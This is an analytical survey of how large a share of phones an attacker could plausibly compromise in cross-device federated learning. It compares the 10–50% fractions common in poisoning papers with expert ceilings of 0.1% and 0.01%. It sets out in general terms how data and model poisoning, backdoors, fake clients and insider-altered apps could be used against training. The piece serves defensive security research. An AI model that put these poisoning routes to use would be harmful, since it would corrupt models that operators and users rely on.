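# Plausible Fractions of Compromised Clients in Cross-Device Federated Learning

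## What the compromised fraction measures

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device improves a copy of the model with its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold messages and photographs that could improve a model but are often too private to copy into a data centre.

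Cross-device federated learning trains a model across phones or other consumer devices. In cross-silo federated learning, organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together in much the same way. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual number of organisations at 2 to 100. If ten banks train together, an attacker who compromises one of them controls 10 percent of the clients. This doesn't show how hard it is to compromise 10 percent of the phones behind a popular app, so the cross-silo case can be set aside.

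Papers on attacks often use Gboard, Google's keyboard app, as their example. It had more than a billion installs by 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's use of federated learning in the app for next-word prediction, auto-correction and longer completions. Next-word prediction suits federated learning well because the word the user types next is the right answer, so ordinary typing produces labeled training examples.

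### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Let N stand for the size of the population, meaning all devices that the server could call on to train a given model, and n for the size of the cohort, the devices it selects for one round. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe the system that Google built for Android phones. For the keyboard, a round goes roughly like this:

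1. A phone with the app checks in with the server while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi. It also needs a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.
2. The server picks a cohort at random from the phones that have checked in, typically a few hundred. It picks about 30 percent more than it needs, because some will drop out.
3. Each selected phone downloads the current model and a training program.
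4. The phone trains the model on text that its user has typed, in many small corrections that each reduce the prediction error. The difference between the corrected model and the downloaded one is the phone's update, and the phone sends it to the server.
5. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and begins again with a new cohort.

The average is a weighted one. If phone k trained on dₖ examples and computed the update uₖ, the server changes the model by

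(d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + dₙuₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

A phone with 200 typed sentences therefore counts twice as much as a phone with 100. In Google's version, the phone reports this sentence count, dₖ, along with its update because the server never receives the text.

Google has since moved Gboard training to a different design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and the training runs on servers, inside secure hardware that runs only programs published in advance. Because phones in that system no longer compute updates, an attacker who controls one has no update to tamper with, but can presumably still falsify the data it uploads. Most of the argument about compromised fractions developed around the older design, in which the phone does the training.

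### Poisoning

An attacker who controls some clients can use them to send the server harmful updates, which researchers call poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data on the device, such as typed text, and lets the training software run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which requires control over the training software.

The attacker's aim also matters. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse for everyone, so that the keyboard's suggestions become less useful. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. A keyboard with a backdoor might suggest one brand name after the words "the best phone is".

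These differences affect how many phones an attacker can compromise. Changing what someone's keyboard has recorded takes less access than rewriting the training software. Avent and colleagues note that many more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially in the cross-device setting. Any estimate of a plausible fraction therefore needs to specify the type of attack.

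### Compromised and fake clients

A compromised client is a genuine device participating in training that an attacker owns or has taken over. A fake client is a participant the attacker has invented, such as an emulated phone on a desktop computer, with no real user. This distinction is still standard, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) uses it to classify malicious clients.

Fake clients are much cheaper than hijacked phones. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that one machine can run many emulated phones, and that the attacker fully controls each one without having to get past anyone's anti-malware software. If a system lets fake clients in, the attacker's share is not limited by how many phones they can hijack.

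Whether fake clients can join depends on the operator. Google's system uses Android's remote attestation to check that a request comes from a genuine device running the genuine app, though Bonawitz and colleagues say only that it "helps to ensure" this. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) go further and assume that production systems keep fake clients out, because a company facing millions of fake accounts ought to fix its attestation before deploying federated learning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this for Gboard and Apple's Siri, but think that apps built on third-party software may well be open to fake clients. This distinction seems right. For a large company's keyboard, the relevant number is the share of genuine phones that are compromised. A small app with weak attestation could be vulnerable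 to fake clients even if that share were tiny.

Some cases fall between the two. Bonawitz and colleagues mention content farms, where an operator uses real, unhacked phones to steer a model. Attestation does not help much there, because the phone and the app are both genuine. The phones still count as compromised clients under the definition above, because the attacker owns them.

The two kinds of client have also led to two ways of counting. Cao and Gong divide the number of fake clients by the number of genuine ones, so 100 fake clients added to 1,000 genuine ones count as 10 percent, though they are 9.1 percent of all 1,100 participants. Mozaffari and colleagues divide by the total number of clients. In one of their set-ups, 1 compromised client and 111 fake ones join 999 honest clients, so the fraction is 112 out of 1,111, or 10 percent. The difference between the two methods hardly matters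 below 1 percent, but it grows with the fraction, and at the top of the range Cao and Gong's 25 percent is 20 percent by the other method.

### The definition

The compromised fraction, which Shejwalkar and colleagues write as M, is the number of compromised clients in the population that one attacker controls, divided by N:

M = compromised clients of one attacker / all clients in the population

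Each model has its own population, which consists of the phones that have the app, meet the conditions for training and have an owner who has not opted out. Phones that could never be selected count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. One attacker can therefore have different fractions for different models. If a keyboard company trains a separate model for each language, an attacker whose phones are mostly in one country will control a larger share of the population for that country's language than of all the app's phones.

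The percentage most easily mistaken for M is the share of all phones that carry malware, because security companies publish such figures. The two differ because malware belongs to many operators who don't work together, and many infected phones lack the app or don't meet the conditions for training. Mozaffari and colleagues give the example of hijacked traffic cameras. They suppose that only 1 percent of the devices run the target application, so an attacker who needs 100 usable clients has to acquire 10,000 devices. The attacker could install the application on the rest and fill it with made-up data, but Mozaffari and colleagues count such devices as fake clients because they hold no real user's data.

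The attacker's share of a single cohort is a separate quantity. If the server picks at random and every client is equally likely to be available, this share equals M on average but can be far from it in any single round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two shares mathematically and shows that, when cohorts are small, attackers are likely to form a majority in some round even though they are a minority of the population. In the extreme case of a one-client cohort, the attacker's share is either zero or 100 percent, whatever M is. The share varies less in larger cohorts. *XFED* (2026) includes a simulation with 10,000 clients and 100 of them in each round. At its lowest setting, 1 percent malicious, a cohort contains one attacker on average, and each extra attacker adds one percentage point to the share.

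Clients are not equally available, either. In a mostly American population, Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest, because people charge their phones at night. An attacker who keeps phones charging around the clock would therefore have about four times as large a share of a daytime cohort as of a nighttime one. The bias can also run the other way if hijacked phones tend to be old and slow, because the server rejects late reports. In the same system, 22 percent of training sessions finished but reported too late to be accepted. The newer Gboard system removes some of this bias because the server collects the uploads first, so Daly and colleagues can then use each device's data an equal number of times.

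The last number is the attacker's weight in the average, which depends on how many examples the attacker's phones hold or the attacker claims they hold. The four numbers can differ widely, as in a hypothetical country with 100 million phones, 1 million of which carry some kind of malware. One attacker controls 200,000 of the infected phones. The keyboard's training population is 40 million phones, but it includes only 40,000 of the attacker's, because the others use a different keyboard or have too little memory. Suppose these 40,000 are available four times as often as other phones, and each counts for five times as many examples.

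| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all phones with malware | 1 million / 100 million | 1% |
| Compromised fraction M | 40,000 / 40 million | 0.1% |
| Attacker's expected share of a cohort | (4 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.1 + 99.9) | 0.4% |
| Attacker's weight in the average | (5 × 0.4) / (5 × 0.4 + 99.6) | 2% |

Using the malware rate for M would overstate M tenfold, and using M for the attacker's weight would understate the weight twentyfold. Other assumptions would change the order of these quantities by size. For example, if the attacker's phones were available half as often as the rest, their share of a cohort would be 0.05 percent.

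The factor of five is modest. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data-poisoning client up to 100 times the average amount of data. If 0.1 percent of clients each had that much, and the server weighted by examples without a cap, they would carry about 9 percent of the weight. A cap on the examples that any one phone can contribute closes most of this gap between M and the attacker's weight. M is still an imperfect guide to influence, because in model poisoning the attacker can also make the update itself very large unless the server limits its size.

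### The question

The operator of a system that serves millions of phones cannot look up what fraction of them is compromised. In Google's on-device system, phones take part without a user identity, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can hide individual updates so that the server receives only their sum. The operator has to estimate the fraction from other evidence, such as how many phones are infected, how large known networks of hijacked devices have been, and how much it costs to gain control of a device.

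Many attack papers assume that 10 to 50 percent of clients are compromised, while Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for at most 0.1 percent in data poisoning and 0.01 percent in model poisoning. In a population of one billion phones, these figures range from 100,000 compromised phones to 500 million.

Cao and Gong agree that large fractions of compromised phones are unrealistic in production, but they find this less reassuring than Shejwalkar and colleagues do. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that even a rare compromised client can do serious damage if the server happens to select it near the end of training. That is a fair point about the consequences of a small M, but it doesn't make M any larger. A worst-case estimate of M itself would be the largest share of the training population that a capable, well-funded attacker, rather than a typical one, could plausibly hold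 in genuine phones that run the app and qualify for training.

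## What fractions the poisoning papers assume

Papers on untargeted attacks commonly assume that 10 to 50 percent of clients are compromised. This assumption comes from older research on unreliable computers and has spread through federated learning research largely because papers cite earlier ones for it.

### The first defences and attacks

One oversized update can move a plain average anywhere, so Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed a different aggregation rule, Krum, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Honest updates should cluster together, so the server adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbors and keeps the update with the smallest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, repeats the selection and averages the updates it picks. If n clients take part in a round and m of them are compromised, Krum requires n > 2m + 2. With 50 clients, it can therefore tolerate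 at most 23 attackers, or 46 percent.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two simpler rules that treat each of the model's parameters separately. The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest of the n values and averages the rest, which requires m to be less than half of n.

Researchers then designed attacks to beat these rules. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes within the normal spread of honest updates could get past the rules and still damage the model. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) tailored attacks to particular rules. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) searched for the largest harmful change that a given rule would let through.

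A later survey by Shejwalkar and colleagues reports that the attack papers assume up to 25 percent of clients are compromised, and the defence papers up to 50 percent. The typical simulation had 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. Two of the four critics, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had written one of the papers the survey covers.

### Recent papers

The criticism has not changed this practice much. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make 20 percent of clients malicious by default, in simulations of 50 clients, or 30 for one data set. They describe their threat model as typical, citing Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

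In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) simulate 100 clients, 10 or 20 of them attackers, to evaluate a defence that tests each client's update on other clients' data. They reason that the corrupt fraction should be small because the number of clients is large, and give 10 percent as an example of what is "standard in the literature". They are right to expect a small fraction, but their reasoning doesn't support 10 percent in particular.

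*OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a fraction of up to 30 percent as a "realistic threat model". Its clients are ten simulated hospitals, so 30 percent means three of them. The paper also counts a hospital as faulty if its scanner is poor or it has too little labeled data, which makes 30 percent easier to believe. Neither the small number of clients nor the broader definition of faulty carries over to hijacked phones.

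Other papers assume only that honest clients are in the majority. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows up to half of the devices in an industrial network to be malicious. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) tests with 9 attackers among 25 clients, or 36 percent, and describes its threat model as the standard one for evaluating robust aggregation rules.

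An attacker can also reach a high fraction by adding fake clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) assumes 1,200 genuine clients and adds 20 percent as many fake ones, so the 240 fake clients are 16.7 percent of all participants. The paper's justification is that anyone can join a cross-device system, but that is true only if the app has weak attestation.

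*XFED* deals most directly with the objection that such fractions are unrealistic. Most of its tests have 30 to 200 clients, 20 percent of them malicious. The smallest test uses movement data from the smartphones of 30 people, so the attacker has six phones. The cross-device tests have 50,000 clients according to the main text, but the appendix gives 10,000 for one of the two data sets, which would still mean 2,000 malicious clients.

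*XFED* acknowledges that 20 percent of a system with 1 million participants is 200,000 devices, and that an attacker would struggle to coordinate so many without detection. It therefore proposes an attack in which malware infects the phones once, and each phone then produces its own harmful updates without contacting the others or a central controller. As evidence that this could happen, it cites malware such as Triada and Joker, which silently infected Android phones.

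This removes the work of coordinating the phones, but the malware would still have to reach 200,000 phones in the training population and, because this is model poisoning, gain control of the training software on each one. Triada and Joker are good evidence that silent infection happens. But supporting the 20 percent figure would require a case in which a single attacker's malware reached a fifth of an app's users, and the paper gives none.

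The table lists these assumptions. For the attack papers from 2019 to 2021, it gives the ranges and the reason that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for those papers as a group.

| Paper | Year | Clients | Compromised fraction | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | 2017 | Any number | Just under 50% | Limit of the method |
| Yin and colleagues | 2018 | Any number | Under 50% | Limit of the method |
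| Baruch and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 2019–2021 | 50 to 100 | Up to 25% | Worst-case analysis |
| Choi and colleagues | 2025 | 100 | 10% or 20% | Standard in the literature |
| Karami and colleagues | 2025 | 10 (hospitals) | Up to 30% | Called realistic |
| Han and colleagues | 2025 | Any number | Up to 50% | Honest majority |
| Xie, Fang and Gong | 2025 | 1,200 genuine | 20% fake, relative to genuine | Anyone can join |
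| Guo and colleagues | 2026 | 50 or 30 | 20%, also 10% | Typical threat model |
| *XFED* | 2026 | 30 to 200; 10,000 or more | 20%, also 1% to 30% | Earlier attacks needed about 20% |
| Shome and Eiers | 2026 | 25 | 36% | Honest majority, standard setting |

None of the reasons in the last column is a count or an estimate of compromised devices.

### Where the numbers come from

The word "Byzantine" in many of these titles comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, which describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. The generals stand for computers. A computer with a Byzantine fault may send anything, whether because it is broken or because someone has taken it over. Protocol designers working on this problem ask how many faulty machines a protocol can tolerate, not how many are likely to be faulty.

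In the classic version, the computers have to reach agreement among themselves, and fewer than a third of them can be faulty. Han and colleagues use this limit for one part of their system, a blockchain whose nodes must agree on a shared record. Federated learning usually has a trusted server that combines the clients' updates, which raises the limit to one half.

If the server has only the updates to go on, it can't reliably identify the honest clients once half of all clients are compromised. Suppose that 50 of 100 clients send updates that pull the model one way, the other 50 pull it the opposite way, and only one group is honest. If the two groups swapped roles, the server would receive exactly the same updates, so no rule can pick the honest group in both cases. When fewer than half are compromised, the server can at least look for a majority. The defence by Shome and Eiers, for example,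 finds the most tightly clustered group of 13 among the 25 clients. With nine attackers, any such group must include at least four honest clients.

A proof that covers every fraction up to one half is stronger than one that stops at a quarter, so theorists have good reason to cover the full range. Experiments that test such a defence then naturally use fractions in the upper part of that range.

Small simulations also push the fractions up. One attacker among 100 clients is 1 percent, one among 50 is 2 percent, and one among the ten hospitals is 10 percent. A test at 0.1 percent needs at least 1,000 clients to include one attacker, and a test at 0.01 percent needs at least 10,000.

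Simulations of that size are awkward because researchers usually create clients by dividing a fixed public data set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, enough to give 50 clients 1,000 each but 10,000 clients only five each. Hardware can also be a limit. Xie, Fang and Gong simulated fewer than 1,500 clients, but their server still ran short of memory, so they left out one result and used a simpler data set in some tests. Larger simulations are still possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues used between 1,000 and 34,000 clients in their cross-device tests and had the server select 25 to 50 per round.

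The 20 percent figure seems to have survived because attacks need it. According to *XFED*, earlier research shows that a successful attack typically requires about 20 percent of the clients, and the paper's own experiments use that fraction by default. This is sensible for comparing a new attack with older ones under equal conditions, but using the figure as an estimate of M would be circular, because it is based on what an attacker needs to succeed. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly suspect that the literature as a whole uses unrealistic settings because untargeted attacks are hard to make work in realistic ones.

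### The stress-test defence

The best argument for assuming high fractions is that they serve as a stress test rather than a forecast. An attacker with 30 percent of the clients can do anything an attacker with 1 percent can do, by letting most of them behave honestly. A proof that no attacker with 30 percent can push the model's error above some level therefore covers every smaller share too. The operator then doesn't have to estimate M, which is an advantage because M is hard to observe.

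A wide margin also protects against bad luck in client selection. If 1 percent of the population is compromised and the server picks 100 clients at random, about one round in 1,900 will contain six or more attackers. A rule that tolerates 30 attackers handles such a round easily. The margin also helps with surprises, such as a newly discovered flaw that lets someone hijack far more phones than expected.

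This argument is sound for proofs. But much of the evidence in the literature comes from experiments that test a particular attack against a particular defence, and a result at 20 percent does not automatically apply to smaller fractions. *XFED* contains a counterexample in FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. FoolsGold did poorly against few attackers, better against more, and worse again at the highest fractions, so testing it only in the middle of the range would overstate its effectiveness.

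Rankings of attacks can change as well. Guo and colleagues combined four existing attacks with their own technique, which confines the harmful change to a small part of the model, and tried them against plain averaging. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the attack designed against Krum was the strongest of the four, with an error rate of 73.5 percent, and the one designed against the trimmed mean was the weakest, with 61.8 percent. With five attackers, the two had changed places, at 18.3 and 50.8 percent. (Without any attack, the error rate was about 11 percent.)

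The choice of fraction also affects how good a defence looks. In the same experiments, an older attack called Min-Max raised the error rate under Multi-Krum to 43.1 percent when a fifth of the clients were malicious, but only to 11.8 percent when a tenth were. Since halving the fraction makes this much difference, a ranking at 10 percent probably can't be trusted at 0.01 percent, which is a thousand times lower.

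This weakens one of the conclusions in *XFED*, which disputes the claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is robust enough for real systems. *XFED* tests model poisoning with no less than 1 percent of clients compromised. That is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for this type of attack, so the two papers have not really tested the same conditions.

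### The price of a wide margin

An operator who prepares for 20 percent attackers accepts the drawbacks of a robust rule even if the true share is tiny. A trimmed mean set for 20 attackers among 100 clients drops the 20 largest and the 20 smallest values of every parameter. If the round has no attackers, all 40 dropped values come from honest clients.

The loss of accuracy depends on the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6 percent accuracy, the median 84.2 percent, and Krum only 46.9 percent, presumably because Krum keeps a single client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum lost 0.4 points compared with plain averaging. The trimmed mean and norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set size, lost nothing. The accuracy argument is therefore strong against Krum but very weak against the trimmed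 mean.

Computation is a more general problem. Krum and similar defences compare every pair of updates, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. In the defence by Choi and colleagues, the number of checks grows with the assumed number of attackers, m. The system checks each update against the data of 2m + 1 clients, so that honest clients always outnumber attackers in that group. For 100 clients, this makes 300 checks per round if the operator assumes one attacker, 2,100 for 10 and 4,100 for 20.

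Privacy adds to the computation because most robust rules have to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Choi and colleagues use cryptography that lets several machines run the checks jointly without seeing the data, but this is slower than working on plain updates.

These drawbacks matter less if a simple defence is good enough. Norm bounding takes little computation and did not reduce accuracy in the comparison above, so an operator could reasonably adopt it without determining M. The assumed fraction becomes important when someone uses results at 20 or 30 percent to justify a rule that needs much more computation or substantially reduces accuracy.

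### Backdoor papers

Backdoor research has followed a different convention. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) considered attackers who controlled less than 1 percent of participants, and a line of backdoor papers has used similarly small fractions since.

The attacker's aim explains much of the difference. In an untargeted attack, honest clients' updates counteract the attacker in every round by pulling the model back towards accuracy on ordinary inputs. Honest clients rarely have the inputs that a backdoor targets, so their updates do much less to correct it. If the size of updates is not limited, one compromised client in the cohort can also be enough.

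The common criticism that poisoning papers assume 10 to 50 percent of clients are compromised is fair only for papers on untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues limited their survey to those attacks.

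## The expert estimate of 0.1 percent or less

The best-known alternative to the high fractions comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage at Google. They set the values that they consider practical beside those in earlier work on untargeted attacks. These are the rows that bear on the compromised fraction in cross-device systems:

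| Setting | Practical, according to the four authors | Earlier untargeted work |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the population | 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Clients selected per round | A small fraction | All |
| Compromised fraction, data poisoning | At most 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Compromised fraction, model poisoning | At most 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
| Poisoned data per compromised client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

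The two ceilings look more exact in the table than in the text, where the authors write "on order of up to" before both numbers. It therefore seems fair to read them as powers of ten. A fraction of 0.2 percent would hardly contradict them, but 5 percent would. The authors also describe 0.1 percent as a large percentage for a production system, whereas the papers they criticise assume much higher fractions.

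### The two attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by what they can change (the data or the update), whether they know the current model, and whether they can adjust the attack during training. Of the eight possible combinations, they consider only two practical. One attacker poisons the data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other has broken into the phones, reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes a new harmful update each time.

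The paper rejects the other six threat models mostly because their assumptions about the attacker conflict. Anyone who controls the training software can read the model it downloads, so model poisoning without knowledge of the model makes no sense. An attacker who can read the model has little reason to poison only the data. Without that access, an attacker has no basis for adapting the attack during training.

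This leaves out some mixed cases. Avent and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows an out-of-date version of the model because a phone under the attacker's control took part in an earlier round. Such an attacker could break into a single phone and use what they learn from it to choose better poisoned data for many others. That would make data poisoning more effective without increasing the number of phones.

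An attacker who poisons training data can compromise more clients than one who writes model updates directly, but has less control over each client's update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference in control with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of its two inputs. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, so no poisoned example can produce a slope of 50. An attacker who writes the update directly can submit 50 or any other value.

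### Access to the phone

The ceiling is lower for model poisoning because the attack requires more access to the device. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a data poisoner needs no access to the training program or its memory, while a model poisoner has to get past the operating system's protections and keep that access, because the attack continues throughout training.

Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because poisoned data ends up changing the update. An attacker who controls the training software can also feed it false data, so the share of phones open to data poisoning can't be smaller than the share open to model poisoning.

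The factor of ten between the ceilings is much less certain, and it probably depends on how the attacker gets the phones. Phone owners can poison a keyboard's data by typing, so an attacker who pays them needs no technical access, and the gap could be far wider than tenfold. Malware on a stranger's phone is more limited because Android normally keeps each app's data separate from other apps. Malware that can get past this separation may also be close to controlling the training software, in which case the gap would be narrow.

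One way to build a botnet (a set of compromised devices that one operator can command remotely) is to take over a popular app or an SDK, a software component that developers build into their apps. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this route themselves. If the component runs inside the keyboard app, the attacker gets the same deep access on every phone at once and would not have to break into each one separately.

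The two types of attack are also hard to tell apart in practice. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) present an attack that changes which examples the phone trains on, favouring those that are difficult for the model, without altering the examples themselves. They call this data poisoning and point out that it needs permission to read the data but not to change it. However, the attacker also has to replace the part of the training software that picks the examples. If data poisoning means leaving the software unchanged, this attack belongs with model poisoning, and its ceiling should be 0.01 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

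Only the data-poisoning ceiling still seems relevant to Gboard's newer design, because phones no longer compute updates there.

Shejwalkar and colleagues add that a botnet is expensive and that its owner could make more money from other uses, such as bank fraud. This argument is reasonable for criminals, but it doesn't apply to a rival company that wants to make a competing service slightly worse, which the paper elsewhere suggests as a possible motive.

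### Fake accounts

Both ceilings cover only genuine phones and assume that operators keep fake clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that operators should do so, but that doesn't establish that they all do. To illustrate the scale of the problem, their paper cites a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. A large company can evidently catch huge numbers of fakes, but people also create that many. An attested phone is much harder to fake than a Facebook account, though.

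Avent and colleagues note that fake clients may also be much harder to spot in federated learning than in other systems, because the server cannot look at a client's data. Operators cannot count on the available software to limit the damage either. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning, nine of them from industry. Only three come with an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. Such rules are separate from attestation, so their absence doesn't prove that fake clients can get in, but it is a reason to doubt that every deployed system has adequate protection.

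Mozaffari and colleagues describe two groups of papers, one assuming that less than 1 percent of clients are compromised and the other that more than 10 percent are fake. In their view, the low figure suits well-protected systems, such as Gboard or the system of the Chinese online bank WeBank, while the high figure suits poorly protected apps or models trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts.

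They place connected cameras and wi-fi routers between these. An attacker might break into a few such devices, train an image generator on the data found on them, and use the generated images to prepare updates for many fake clients. The number of compromised devices could then stay below the ceilings of Shejwalkar and colleagues while the attacker's total share of clients exceeded 10 percent. A low compromised fraction is therefore little reassurance to an operator who can't rule out fake clients.

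### Insiders

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, for example as an insider at the company that makes the app. But they think such an insider could probably control the training server too, which would put the case outside the usual threat model. Shome and Eiers, for instance, assume an honest server. Avent and colleagues note that whoever controls the server can easily poison the model, and they set server compromise aside in their discussion of attacks.

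If the insider does control the server, the argument works, because they could change the model directly and the number of phones they had would no longer matter.

The weak point is the assumption that access to the phones brings access to the server. The app and the server are separate software, and in a large company different teams may maintain them. An engineer who can slip a change into the next release of the app may have no control over the server. A supplier whose SDK is part of the app is even less likely to control it. Attestation wouldn't stop either of them, because the altered app would be the genuine release.

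Such an attacker could end up controlling nearly all the clients. Because a new release reaches users gradually, the compromised fraction would pass through 10 to 50 percent on its way up, unless someone noticed in time. This is probably the most believable route to the fractions that the attack papers assume, but it gives their experiments only limited support because the fraction wouldn't stay at 20 percent for long. Once it passed one half, no aggregation rule could rely on an honest majority.

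Liu and colleagues come close to describing this attacker. They suppose that the altered code enters "through system development or maintenance", but they limit the attacker to 10 percent of clients. Someone who could change the code during development would have little reason to stop at 10 percent.

Avent and colleagues had left open whether an attacker is likely to compromise both the server and a large number of devices, or whether it is enough to assume one or the other. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer this question for insiders but offer no cases as evidence. Their upper limits are therefore more convincing for outsiders, who have to acquire phones one at a time or through malware, than for insiders, who can change the app itself.

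### Where the two numbers come from

For both ceilings, Shejwalkar and colleagues cite the survey by Avent and colleagues and the notes from Google's 2020 workshop on federated learning. For the table as a whole, they also cite Bonawitz and colleagues' description of Google's system.

The survey supports only the claim that the ceiling is higher for data poisoning. It gives no ratio between the two ceilings, and its chapter on attacks and failures mentions neither 0.1 percent nor 0.01 percent. The chapter does mention 10 percent, as the share of devices compromised in an experiment where those devices planted a backdoor. It also describes a type of defence that limits the size of updates and adds random noise, and says that researchers don't yet know how to adjust it to the fraction of malicious devices.

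The survey's chapter on privacy lists as an open question what fraction of clients it is reasonable to assume an attacker might compromise. Kairouz and Ramage were among the 2019 survey's many authors and later helped to propose an answer.

The remaining source is the workshop notes, a shared online document that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe as a discussion among experts. They don't say how many experts favoured these values or how anyone arrived at them. Their paper contains no count of infected phones and no calculation of either number. The ceilings are expert judgement, and their round values suggest that they are order-of-magnitude estimates.

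This group's judgement deserves some weight because Google presumably knows how often phones fail attestation, how much abuse its services attract and how many phones take part in training. Outsiders can see little of this. But Google also has an interest in the answer, since it had built Gboard's training on federated learning, and the paper concludes that such systems are highly robust even with simple defences that need few resources.

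Two facts make this interest less of a concern. The acknowledgements list US defence and science agencies as funders, and the two university authors were arguing against assumptions they had made in an earlier attack paper. But nobody outside the discussion can tell whether 0.1 percent came from internal data or an informed guess, so it would be wrong to cite it as a measurement.

### How later papers use the estimate

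Shejwalkar's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), repeats the table and the argument with the same sources. It adds that Gboard has about 1 billion installations, so 25 percent would mean 250 million Android phones. Yet an earlier chapter tests a new defence against untargeted attacks with 10 and 20 percent of clients malicious. Shejwalkar explains the high fractions in his attack experiments by saying that most existing defences claim to withstand up to 25 percent. This is the stress-test argument again, so his use of high fractions is consistent with the low expert estimate.

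Other papers have repeated the numbers less precisely. Mozaffari and colleagues use a category of "less than 1 percent", which includes the original ceilings, but their paper deals with model poisoning, for which the ceiling was 100 times lower, at 0.01 percent. They seem to have meant the category as a rough label for a group of papers, not as a new estimate.

In *BadSampler*, Liu and colleagues reproduce the table of practical settings and credit it to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but they list a ceiling of 10 percent for data poisoning, where the original has 0.1 percent. They give no reason for the difference. Elsewhere, they call anything below 20 percent realistic. They test their attack at 5 and 10 percent and state that the experiments respect every practical setting in the table, but even 5 percent is 50 times the original ceiling.

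Their simulation could not have met the original ceiling anyway. They divide 48,000 CIFAR-10 training images among clients at an average of 860 each, which gives about 56 clients, so a single attacker is already 1.8 percent of the total.

Chen and colleagues, none of whom worked on the 2022 paper, reach a similar view. They call fractions of 20 to 50 percent unrealistic and say that a small percentage is closer to practice, without giving a number. Their reason is the cost of building and running a botnet, for which they cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the ceilings.

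They also make an argument of their own, which concerns the random selection of clients. Many attacks assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, and the attack needs at least four attackers among them. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants to be 99 percent sure of this in a given round must compromise 71 of the 100 clients. (The answer is 69 if the server can't pick the same client twice in a round, but the point stands.)

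Another of their calculations is less convincing. They assume the server picks 10 percent of clients per round, put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, and call it almost impossible. But this is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients would have at least one client selected in each of the five rounds about 13 percent of the time. Both calculations are about what an attacker can do with a given fraction of clients, so they don't help to estimate the fraction itself.

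The open disagreement in *XFED* is also mostly about consequences, since it concerns whether plain averaging is safe. None of these later papers contains a measurement that would justify raising or lowering the ceilings.

### One percentage for every population

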